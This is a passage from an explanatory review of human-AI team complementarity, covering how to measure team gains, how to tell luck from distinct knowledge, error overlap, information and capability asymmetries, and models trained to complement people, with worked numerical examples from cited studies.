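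*Tree-Based Formalization*, a follow-up by Ferrario alone, closes this loophole by comparing the team with the better of the two independent answers on every instance. A team that only selects between those answers can then score at most zero, which it does by picking the right answer whenever there is one. The paper recommends this stricter comparison for work such as medical diagnosis, where individual errors matter. It accepts the usual comparison where the alternative is to use a single member for every instance and average performance is what matters.

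A team that passes the stricter comparison must have done something other than select. When a team fails, the stricter comparison is no more informative than the usual one. In the 25-instance example, the better of the two answers is wrong 5 times. The team that interacts and the team that only selects each make 9 errors, so both score −4, although only the interacting team found any new correct answers.

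### What the division is for

Ferrario and colleagues make the practical objection that complementarity can only be measured after the fact. A doctor can't use such a measure to decide whose answer to believe about a current patient. If the correct answer were already available, nobody would need the AI's prediction. A past result may also stop applying once developers update the AI or people learn to use it differently. Hemmer and colleagues name differences in information and capability as sources of complementarity, but Ferrario and colleagues find that the Hemmer model doesn't explain how a team compares and reconciles two answers.

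Hemmer and colleagues have a good reply to the first point. They say the correct answer may emerge only later, and they intend the division for analysing teams and comparing ways of organising them. A hospital that reviews last year's diagnoses to plan next year's work doesn't need a live measure. Ferrario and colleagues themselves recommend a similar approach, treating past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about validation, training and monitoring.

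Hemmer and colleagues can also point out that their sum is exact. The team in their example makes four fewer errors than the AI, however one re-sorts the parts. Ferrario and colleagues call this total effect the gross gain and want researchers to report it. Their complaint that complementarity ignores the size of the gain therefore applies to the pass-or-fail test, but not to the total effect.

Parts that add up exactly are not necessarily useful for diagnosis, though, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 give the same total. The two lost answers were errors "due to the collaboration", as Hemmer and colleagues could say in defence of their version, because the AI alone would have got them right. But the three answers taken from the person were due to the collaboration in the same sense, because the AI alone would have got them wrong. Hemmer and colleagues' formulas count a positive collaborative effect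 on an instance only when the team's answer is better than either member's, but they count any harm as a negative effect, so adding the two together hides both.

The objection about cost still stands, because the formulas contain no term for the effort behind a gain. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = gain − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution demands per unit of resources used. Suppose a hospital wants at least one error avoided per hour of a radiologist's time. The interacting team avoids 4 errors but takes 10 minutes for each of the 25 patients, or about 4.2 hours, so its net gain is −0.2 errors. The selecting team also avoids 4 errors, and if it needs only 2 minutes per patient, its net gain is 3.2 errors.

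The result depends heavily on λ, which Ferrario and colleagues say an institution should set openly, for example by adopting an explicit rule or consulting the people affected. They describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a speaker recognition tool usually agree. Working together improves accuracy slightly, but the examiner has to document every extra step well enough to defend it in court, and this delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory welcomes the gains when they require little extra work or delay, but doesn't try to maximise them.

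## Telling different knowledge from different luck

Inherent potential can come from luck as well as from the weaker member knowing things the better member doesn't. Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right, independently of the other. On average, both are right on 49 questions, only the person on 21, only the AI on 21, and neither on 9. Best-of-both accuracy is 91%, so the inherent potential is 21 points.

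The answers alone are not enough to realise any of this gain. When the two parties disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so any rule that uses only their answers gets 21 of the 42 disagreements right on average. Adding the 49 questions that both got right gives 70, the same as either party alone. Doing better requires some further sign of who is right on a particular question, such as how confident each party is.

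Even a person who knows nothing can create inherent potential. If an AI gets 80% of four-option questions right and the person picks options at random, the person will be right on about a quarter of the AI's mistakes. That is an inherent potential of 5 percentage points.

### Asking the same questions again

Now replace the two guessers with two specialists. Each specialist knows the answers to 70 of the 100 questions and always gets the other 30 wrong, and they have 49 known questions in common. Their first-round results look just like the guessers', but a second round on the same questions separates the two pairs:

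| Average results on 100 questions | Two guessers | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's score in either round | 70 | 70 |
| Best-of-both accuracy in the first round | 91 | 91 |
| Questions only the person got right in the first round | 21 | 21 |
| Of these, person right in the second round | 14.7 | 21 |
| Of these, AI right in the second round | 14.7 | 0 |
| Second-round score if each question goes to whoever was right in the first | 70 | 91 |

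Lucky guesses show up quickly when a question is repeated. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calculates that a model guessing at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting a question right ten times out of ten.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, used repeated answers to test whether AI models really have different strengths. They trained five copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. A copy counted as able to solve a problem if at least 2 of its 16 answers were right. Choosing the best copy for each problem beat the best single copy by 11.3 percentage points.

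To find out how much of this was luck, they pooled the 80 results for each problem and dealt them at random into five groups of 16, as if all the copies had been equally good at that problem. The random groups still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. In another check, they chose the best copy for each problem using 8 of each copy's answers and scored it on its other 8, which left a gap of only 2.0 points. Small real differences remain possible, because their tests missed a simulated advantage of about 5 points half the time.

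When Cakiroglu and colleagues trained models more heavily on two different sets of problems, the tests detected specialists. Choosing the better of two such models for each problem gained 5.4 points, against about 3 expected by chance. But none of the routing rules they tried predicted well enough which model to use, at least when 2 right answers out of 16 counted as success. In a separate check, they altered the results so that a visible feature of each problem showed which model was stronger, and a router then gained 7.9 of the 14.6 points available. A stable difference is therefore useful for selection only if something about the question reveals it in advance.

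In Hemmer and colleagues' 25-instance example, either the person or the AI is right, but not both, on 18 instances. The AI is right on 10 of these, so a selection rule beats the AI alone only if it picks the right party on more than 10 of the 18 (56%).

Repeating a question works less well with people, because they remember their earlier answers. An experimenter can instead ask several people the same question, but then differences between the people are mixed with each person's luck.

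### How far errors overlap

Most experiments record only one answer per party and question, so researchers often look at whether the two parties make mistakes on the same questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency and measure it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance. If the two parties' accuracies are p and q, they will both be right or both be wrong by chance on a share of questions equal to

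expected overlap = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kappa compares this with the observed share:

kappa = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

A kappa of 1 means the two parties err on exactly the same questions, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means they overlap less. In the 25-instance example, the observed overlap is 7 of 25, or 28%, and the expected overlap is 50.4%, so kappa is about −0.45. Kappa is about 0.26 on Xu and colleagues' test questions, where people and GPT-5-mini shared more errors than chance predicts.

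Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa was 0.33 between two people on average, but only about 0.07 between a person and a standard neural network of the time. If each had been right 70% of the time, a person and the network would have had an inherent potential of about 20 points, and two people about 14.

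Kappa can't show whether such potential comes from knowledge, though. When both parties have the same accuracy a, the two measures have a fixed relationship:

inherent potential = a(1 − a)(1 − kappa)

The guessers and the specialists both have a kappa of 0 and an inherent potential of 21 points. A positive kappa doesn't rule out luck either. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two parties each have a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one. Their errors cluster on the hard questions, which gives a kappa of 0.19. They still have an inherent potential of 17 points, although neither has an advantage on any question.

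Differences in difficulty can be large in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compared five sessions of the same model on the same problems. Apart from sampling noise, the model's success rate on each problem barely changed between sessions. Whether one attempt at a problem was right had a correlation of 0.40 with whether another attempt at it was right, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others.

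Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa in terms of copying. If two parties are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 is what one would see if the second copied 30% of its results from the first and produced the rest independently. When accuracies differ, kappa is harder to interpret, and it can be low even when the team has no inherent potential. For example, if an AI is right 95% of the time and a person 70%, kappa can't exceed 0.22, even if the person is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong.

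Small samples make kappa unreliable too. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about 0.2 wide. For two parties with 70% accuracy, that corresponds to about 4 percentage points of inherent potential. They recommend at least 1,000 questions. When they reanalysed earlier comparisons of people with 52 image models, people still resembled each other more than they resembled the models, but many of the differences between models did not hold up.

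### Whether the person adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a person's decisions contain information that a model's inputs lack. A doctor, for example, can't forget a patient and decide again, so the test pairs different cases with identical inputs and randomly swaps the person's decisions within each pair. If the person adds only noise to those inputs, the swapped decisions should be right about as often as the real ones. If the real decisions are reliably better, the person must have used other information, and no model restricted to the same inputs can fully replace that person.

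They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score based on nine characteristics could have guided the same decision. Admission counted as correct if the patient then needed an urgent intervention, died within 30 days or came back after being discharged. By this standard, the doctors were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. (The doctors were more cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, and the rule would have admitted 73%.)

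Despite their lower accuracy, the doctors knew things that the score didn't include. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as one possible reason, which the score omits but a doctor can ask about.

The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Admitting a patient could make an urgent intervention more likely, which would make the doctor look right, although at these hospitals a different specialist usually decided whether to intervene. A positive result also doesn't guarantee that a team can improve on its better member. The 70% guesser from the start of this section would pass the test because the guesser's answers carry information about the truth, but choosing between the two guessers' answers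 doesn't improve on the better guesser.

The missing step is to ask how much the extra information is worth for a particular decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the added value of a signal as

added value = best payoff using the decisions and the signal − best payoff using the decisions alone

Here "best payoff" means the average result an ideal decision-maker would get by knowing how the decisions, the signal and the truth are related. Estimating it involves training one model to predict the truth from the decisions and the signal, and another to predict it from the decisions alone. The next step is to choose the best action under each prediction and compare the results.

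For the two guessers, how much the person's answer adds depends on how the team is scored. If only right answers count, it adds nothing. But if "yes" and "no" are equally common and the team reports a probability, the person's answer reduces the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.18. When the two agree, their answer is right 84% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Knowing whether they agree doesn't help the team choose an answer, but a hospital could use it to decide which patients need another test.

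Guo and colleagues tested their measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They built two AIs with average errors of about 14%, but one used two features that participants couldn't interpret. The estimated added value of its predictions was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other AI. People improved only slightly more with it, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. When the interface also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked, the improvements were 6.9 and 5.3 points. These improvements are relative to people working alone, so they don't establish complementary team performance.

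Information can also get lost when people use an AI. In data on deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information that Guo and colleagues considered, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

### Conditions for a gain

The two guessers can use confidence as a further sign of who is right. In a standard model from psychology, each party sees evidence with normally distributed noise and is more confident when the evidence is clearer. If two parties with independent noise are each right 70% of the time, believing the more confident one raises accuracy to about 77%, so the team gains 7 of the possible 21 points.

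Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this model to study all rules that combine two answers and two confidence levels into a team answer. They conclude that a team can outperform its better member only if the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate parties not much better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy, and it falls as the number of answer options rises. They checked this on 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers. Pairings below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

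The data support the general claim that less correlated errors allow larger gains, but the formulas are less convincing. For two independent parties with 70% accuracy, the formula for the best possible team gives 93%, which is above the 91% ceiling for selection and far above the 77% possible under the model itself. The sharp threshold is also doubtful, because if two parties are equally accurate and their evidence is jointly normal, combining their confidence always improves accuracy unless the evidence is perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy rises from 70% to 70.5%, which is too small a gain for most experiments to detect.

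Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude discussions that generate new answers. Highly correlated errors are therefore reason to expect little from combining existing answers, but a discussion might still help by generating new ones.

In forecasting, people often don't know how good an AI is, because the outcomes needed to check it take time or money to obtain. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be sure to benefit from its forecasts. Their basic model treats each forecast as the truth plus normally distributed error. The person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and to the AI's forecasts, but has only a lower limit for how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. A rule that is guaranteed to improve on the person alone exists if

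c < m × s

where c is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, m is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and s is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is due to error. If m is 0.4 and half of the person's variance is error, c must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster with only 10% error, it must be below 0.04. Uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors always meet the condition, as long as m is positive. If the person knew exactly how good the AI was, any information that the AI added would be enough.

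Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with GPT-5's. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Several prompts designed to make the errors less similar reduced the correlation, but only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning, made it negative, and only for the social science experiments. In that case, the best combination of the two forecasts had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone.

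The error correlation of 0.96 probably overstates how alike the forecasts were. Suppose a person and an AI each say "40%" or "60%" at random, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors still have a correlation of 0.96 because both are measured against the same yes-or-no outcome. The benchmark forecasts were also oddly poor. Their average squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, whereas always answering "50%" would give at most 0.25.

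Whether a team gains also depends on how people weigh what the AI tells them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook that the AI's information partly repeats their own. In this model, a team can outperform both the person and the AI alone only if their knowledge doesn't overlap too much and the AI isn't so capable that it would do better alone. If the overlap is low, any AI below that level of ability is good enough. If the overlap is higher, the AI must also be good enough for its help to outweigh the harm from people misusing it.

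Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumptions about how people reason or combine answers. They consider yes-or-no decisions by teams that never reject an answer both members agree on. Such a team beats both members exactly when, in cases where they disagree, the member it sides with is right more than half the time, both when that member is the person and when it is the AI. If the AI is the better member, the condition on siding with the person is enough. These conditions are exact because they restate the team's score in terms of its final decisions, so nobody can check them until the team has made those decisions.

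They checked the conditions in seven clinical studies in which doctors answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Teams outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, doesn't separate the successes from the failures. It was 0.01, 0.13 and 0.36 in the three studies where teams gained, and 0.04, 0.15, 0.34 and 0.37 in the four where they didn't. Which member was more accurate alone was a better predictor. The doctors were more accurate in all three successes, and the AI was more accurate in all four failures.

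In a study of knee scans, the radiologists' and the AI's errors overlapped barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.04, so there was plenty of inherent potential. But when the radiologists kept their own answer after the AI disagreed, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In a study of bowel lesions, errors overlapped more, with a kappa of 0.36, but the doctors who kept their own answer were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their final decisions were about 3 points more accurate than their first answers and about 7 points more accurate than the AI's.

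## Information asymmetry as a source of gains

The emergency doctors knew things about their patients that the risk score didn't include. Hemmer and colleagues call such a difference in inputs information asymmetry. Either the human or the AI can have the extra information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, which an image classifier can't, while a driving assistance system receives laser sensor data that the driver never sees.

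A human and an AI that have different information can produce both kinds of gain. The gain is inherent if one party's extra information is enough to settle a case, and collaborative if settling it takes information from both. What the parties need to tell each other depends on how their evidence combines.

### Evidence that adds up

Suppose a treatment is right for a patient if the total evidence for it exceeds 10 points. The person has 6 points of evidence and the AI has a different 6, so each rejects the treatment. Together they have 12 points, so the treatment is right.

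Whether "no" was a reasonable answer depends on what evidence the other party might have had. Suppose each party has a whole number of points of evidence, from 0 to 8, with all nine values equally likely and independent of the other party's. If the person has 6 points, the total exceeds 10 only when the AI has at least 5, which has a probability of 4 in 9, or 44%. So the person is right to answer no, and a party should answer yes only with 7 or 8 points.

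A single difference in inputs produces both inherent and collaborative potential. Each party alone is wrong on 17 of the 81 equally likely combinations. The person is right on 14 of the AI's 17 errors, which is inherent potential. Both wrongly answer no on the other 3 (6 and 6, 5 and 6, 6 and 5), which is collaborative potential.

The table gives the person's errors after hearing from the AI, if the person knows how the evidence arises and draws the best possible conclusion:

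| What the AI passes on | Person's errors in 81 cases | New correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 0 |
| Its yes or no | 10 | 0 |
| Its probability | 0 | 3 |
| Its evidence | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a person and an AI each hold between 0 and 8 points, with every number equally likely, and each sees only their own points. They must judge whether their total exceeds 10. Hearing only the other's yes or no often helps. For example, a person with 5 points who hears "yes" can be certain that the total exceeds 10, because the AI would say "yes" only if it had at least 7. But if both have 6 points, each says "no" even though the total is 12. The AI's "no" tells the person that it has 6 points or fewer, which lowers the person's probability that the total exceeds 10 from 44% to 29%. The same happens to the AI, so both grow more confident in the wrong answer, and repeating their verdicts won't correct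 it.

A probability is more useful because it shows how much evidence the AI has. If the AI's probability is 44%, a person who knows the set-up can work out that the AI has 6 points and add them to their own. A probability of zero could mean 0, 1 or 2 points, but in each case the total can't exceed 10. A person who instead averages the two probabilities gets 44% again and still answers no.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a similar example from medicine. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI use separate evidence, and each flags 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1%. The doctor therefore needs to know that the AI flagged the patient. If the AI reported only that it would not recommend treatment,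 which is also true, the doctor would not learn about the flag.

If treatment requires a probability above 6.5%, the AI's flag would never change a decision on its own, so the AI would appear worthless if tested alone. The paper proves that the value a signal adds to what a person already knows can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of the signal's value alone.

### Evidence that is useless until combined

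In some cases even probabilities don't help. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, exclusive-or. Suppose a drug works only in patients who have exactly one of two gene variants. Each variant occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. The person has the test result for the first variant, and the AI has the result for the second.

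The drug works only if one of them has a positive test result and the other has a negative one. Knowing only their own result, each puts the probability that the drug works at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, because each would give 50% whatever their test had found. Once one of them shares the test result itself, the other can be certain whether the drug works.

If each had to answer yes or no alone, each would be guessing. If the guesses were independent, both would be wrong on a quarter of patients and only one would be wrong on half. The formulas would therefore give an inherent potential of 25 percentage points and a collaborative potential of 25. No rule for choosing between the guesses could realise any of this potential, but exchanging one test result would realise all of it.

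### Exchanging predictions until they agree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who reason perfectly from the same starting assumptions but have seen different evidence. If each knows the probability the other assigns to an event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. Later researchers, whose work Collina and colleagues summarise, turned this into a procedure in which the two people take turns announcing their probabilities and updating them. They come close to agreement after a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how complicated their evidence is.

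Agreement doesn't mean that they have used all their evidence, though. In the gene example they agree on 50% before anyone has spoken.

Aumann's perfect reasoners are also unlike any real person or AI. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces them with parties who only have to be calibrated, which roughly means their predictions match the outcomes on average. The model makes a prediction, the person agrees or gives feedback, the model revises its prediction, and so on until they agree. The final predictions are more accurate than either party's alone. The paper doesn't establish how they compare with predictions from the pooled evidence, a question Collina and colleagues take up.

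To see what a conversation about predictions can add, suppose a patient's hormone level is 110 and the average patient's is 100. An AI has a blood test that reads 130 because a medicine the patient takes has raised the result by 20. Across patients, such distortions are negative as often as positive and vary as much as the true levels do. The AI has no data on the medicine, so it can do no better than to treat half of the 30 points above average as real and estimate 115. A nurse knows the size of the distortion but nothing else about the level, and would estimate 100 for every patient.

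No fixed formula for combining these two estimates can improve on the AI's, because the nurse's estimate is always the same. But when the nurse, who never saw the blood test, hears "115", they can infer that the test read 130, subtract 20 and arrive at 110. This is a collaborative gain, because the AI alone was off by 5 and the nurse alone by 10. Collina and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the best predictions are all simple weighted sums of the available information.

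The nurse doesn't have to understand the AI either. The nurse would learn from a record of past patients that whenever the AI estimated 115, the true level was 130 minus the distortion. Collina and colleagues' procedure requires both parties to learn in this way. Across all the cases where the AI estimated 115 and the nurse replied with a particular number, that reply must do at least as well as any rule available to the nurse that uses only the nurse's own information. The AI has to meet the same standard.

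If both do, their final predictions will be as accurate over a long run of cases as the best rule that uses both parties' information, on one condition. Whenever a rule with all the information can beat a constant guess, at least one party must also be able to beat it, if only slightly, using their own information alone. Weighted sums of limited size meet this condition. The gene example doesn't, because the two test results together determine the answer, while neither result alone predicts it better than chance. The condition is also necessary, because whenever it fails, there are possible cases in which both parties have learned all they can from each other's predictions and a better joint rule still exists.

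They prove a similar result for parties who exchange only recommended actions, under a similar condition. The treatment example does not meet that condition, because once both parties have answered no, neither has any evidence of its own that would justify switching to yes.

These guarantees apply to parties who learn the truth after every case and correct their systematic errors. The theorems don't show that people do this, and the radiologists discussed below did not.

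### Facts that nobody mentions

Exchanging the evidence itself would solve the treatment and gene examples, but groups of people are often bad at it. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied this problem in 1985, and psychologists now call it a hidden profile. Suppose two doctors must choose between treatments X and Y. Both know the same three advantages of Y. X has four advantages, but each doctor knows a different two. Each prefers Y by three to two, although X would win by four to three if they pooled their facts.

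Talking may not reveal this, because a fact that both doctors know has two chances of coming up. If each doctor has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact comes up in 75% of discussions and an unshared one in 50%. Two doctors who already agree may also see no reason to talk, and the same goes for a person and an AI. A hospital that reviewed only cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI would never review the patient with 6 points of evidence on each side.

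Even when the facts do come out, somebody still has to draw the right conclusion from them. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, studied the two steps in teams that consisted only of AI agents. They took questions from law, finance, medicine and software engineering and identified, for each, a minimal set of facts that together determine the answer. Across eight language models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when they divided these facts among a team than when they gave them all to one model. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in long documents. (The 22.9 points may be slightly too high, because every question was one that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts in hand.)

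The 22.9-point gap could come from facts that agents kept to themselves or from conclusions that no agent drew. To separate these, Park and colleagues edited finished conversations and had a model make the final decision again. They inserted sentences that correctly combined facts, without adding new facts or stating the final answer. This raised the success rate by 14.6 points for one version of the model Qwen3 and by 17.7 for another. When the stronger GPT-5.5 made the final decision from the same conversations, the gains were 5.7 and 8.2 points. Part of the difficulty was therefore in combining the facts, and the stronger model needed less help with this. The figures are slightly imprecise because some of the inserted sentences combined a single fact with the list of possible answers.

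Sharing also failed, sometimes for simple reasons. When a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time, the team scored lower than when every agent spoke in turn, by 17.8 points if the facts were spread evenly and by 31.4 if one agent had nearly all of them. The coordinator often asked that agent questions that were too narrow to draw out all its facts. Telling the agent which topics to report on removed most of the extra loss in the uneven case. A doctor who asks an AI about a single symptom could have the same problem, though Park and colleagues did not test people.

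Sharing more information can make results worse. On 44 tax questions, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5% when agents with none of the relevant facts received documents to read and report on. Deleting their messages brought the rate back to 68.9%.

### House prices with and without photographs

Hemmer and colleagues tested information asymmetry by giving some people photographs that an AI didn't have. They trained the AI on about 12,400 houses to predict the listing price from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Then 101 participants valued 15 other houses, each before and after seeing the AI's estimate. Fifty-three participants had the same information as the AI, and the other 48 also saw a photograph of each house.

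| Average per house | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI's error | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team's error | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Collaborative potential | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

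Only the teams with photographs were significantly more accurate than the AI alone. The photographs increased the inherent potential, and people also used 45% of it instead of 34%. The people with photographs seem to have become better at judging when and how far to depart from the AI. If they had simply trusted themselves more, they should also have made more of the AI's good estimates worse. That damage would have shown in the collaborative effect, which hardly changed.

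The experiment is a limited test of pooling, because the information asymmetry ran only one way. People with photographs had everything the AI had about a house, plus the picture. The AI contributed what it had learned from thousands of other prices, which is closer to a difference in capability. It also could not revise its estimate based on what the photograph showed. The experiment had no equivalent of the treatment example, in which each side has evidence that the other lacks.

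On three of the houses, the teams beat both the people and the AI on average. Averaging the two estimates could explain this, but so could selecting one of them, because the comparison is between averages over all participants. Suppose the AI is off by $50,000 on a house, half of the people by $10,000 and the other half by $100,000, so that people are off by $55,000 on average. If the accurate half keep their own estimates and the others adopt the AI's, the teams are off by $30,000 on average, which is better than either the people or the AI, even though nobody has produced a new estimate.

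A fixed weighted average could even account for the whole gain over the AI. Suppose everyone with photographs gave their own estimate a weight of 30% and the AI's 70%. If both estimates always erred in the same direction, the teams' average error would exceed the AI's by about $11,000, which is 30% of the gap between the person's error and the AI's. With errors of average size, the team's error is about $120,000 smaller when the two estimates err in opposite directions, because the errors partly cancel. Opposite errors in about 22% of cases would be enough to turn the $11,000 loss into the observed gain of $15,071. Without photographs, about 20% would be enough.

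These figures are rough. People may well have done something cleverer than mix two numbers, but the published averages don't rule out a simple mixture. The averages are therefore good evidence that photographs helped, but weak evidence that anyone discovered something new by working with the AI.

### Information that overlaps

A person and an AI usually share some information, and the amount they share affects the best way to combine their answers. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* explores this in a simulation. The true value is the sum of ten independent random numbers plus some noise. The simulated person and the model share some of the ten numbers and divide the rest equally, and each makes the best prediction it can. For every test case, the simulation finds the weighted average of the two predictions that comes closest to the true value.

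The best answer was more often a mixture of the two predictions, which the paper counts as a within-instance gain, when the parties had no numbers in common than when they had eight. With eight in common, it was more often one party's prediction unchanged, an across-instance gain. A mixture is best only when the truth lies between the two predictions. Under the simulation's assumptions, this happens in about 45% of cases with no overlap and 33% with eight shared numbers. Otherwise, the closer prediction is best. The simulation uses the true value to pick the weights, so the results don't show that a real team could choose as well.

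A weighted average also misses the main benefit of separate information. If the person's five numbers add up to 6 and the model's other five also add up to 6, each predicts 6 and the truth is about 12. Any weighted average of the two predictions is 6, while their sum is 12. If the person and the model had eight numbers in common, though, adding their predictions would count those eight twice.

People who count shared evidence twice show what economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calculates the cost. In its model the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so better evidence has a higher precision. The average squared error of a person who treats the AI's information as entirely new is

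error = 1/T + 2 × overlap × a / T²

where a is the precision of the AI's evidence and T is the total precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what was known beforehand. If all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone, and the formula gives these results:

| Overlap | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
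|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Someone who allows for the overlap always gains something. For someone who ignores it, the gain disappears when the overlap reaches 75%, and beyond that the AI's advice makes them perform worse than they would alone. With a very weak AI, the advice does harm as soon as the overlap exceeds 50%.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person knows. If it picks up more clues at random from the same sources, the person will already have about the same share of them. Reducing that share would take a new kind of source, such as another sensor, or training the AI specifically to predict what people miss.

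Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment tested radiologists with and without information that the AI lacked. All the radiologists saw the chest X-ray, which was the AI's only input. Depending on the condition, they also got the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. It made the radiologists more accurate, so it contained useful information that the AI didn't have. The AI's probabilities didn't help on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

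The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself cause such harm, because someone who moves part of the way towards good advice still benefits. The radiologists' other mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, can cause it. In another experiment with AI recommendations, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

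The radiologists' task was harder than the formula suggests, because they couldn't tell from a probability what it was based on. A radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the X-ray and then sees that the AI puts the chance of disease at 70% doesn't know whether that figure comes from the same shadow or from something they overlooked. They should hardly change their mind if it comes from the same shadow, but should change it a good deal if it comes from something else.

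## Capability asymmetry as a source of gains

A radiologist can overlook a shadow that is plainly visible on an X-ray. If an AI reading the same X-ray detects the shadow, it has made better use of the same information. Hemmer and colleagues call such a difference capability asymmetry.

People and models process the same input differently partly because they learn in different ways. A person can recognise a dog in a badly distorted photograph from a general idea of what dogs look like, and can learn a new kind of object from a few examples. A model needs far more examples but can detect small variations that people miss. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* found that people and AI made different mistakes even where the AI was more accurate overall.

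If the AI is the better member and each answer is either right or wrong, the formula for the inherent potential can be rewritten as

inherent potential = AI's error rate × share of the AI's errors on which the person is right

If an AI gets 20% of cases wrong and the person gets half of those right, the team has an inherent potential of 10 percentage points. A developer who wants a better teammate can try to raise the share of errors that people can correct, but may have to accept a higher error rate.

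### Training a model for the cases people get wrong

Suppose people get 48 of 50 easy images right and 20 of 50 hard ones. A conventional AI gets 40 of the easy images and 35 of the hard ones right, for a total of 75. An AI trained to concentrate on the hard images gets 25 of the easy images and 45 of the hard ones right, for a total of 70. If people take the easy images and the AI takes the hard ones, the team gets 83 right with the conventional AI and 93 with the specialised one, even though the specialised AI is less accurate on its own.

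Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, developed ways to train such a model. Their system decides for each case whether to answer alone or to ask a person, whose time has a cost. The conventional method trains the model to be as accurate as possible and only then works out when to ask. Wilder and colleagues trained both parts together. In one version, the system gives the person's answer a weight q between 0 and 1, and training minimises

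error of [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's prediction] + cost of asking × q

When q is close to 1, the model's own prediction hardly affects the result, so training does little to improve it on those cases. Training instead improves the model on the cases it will have to handle alone.

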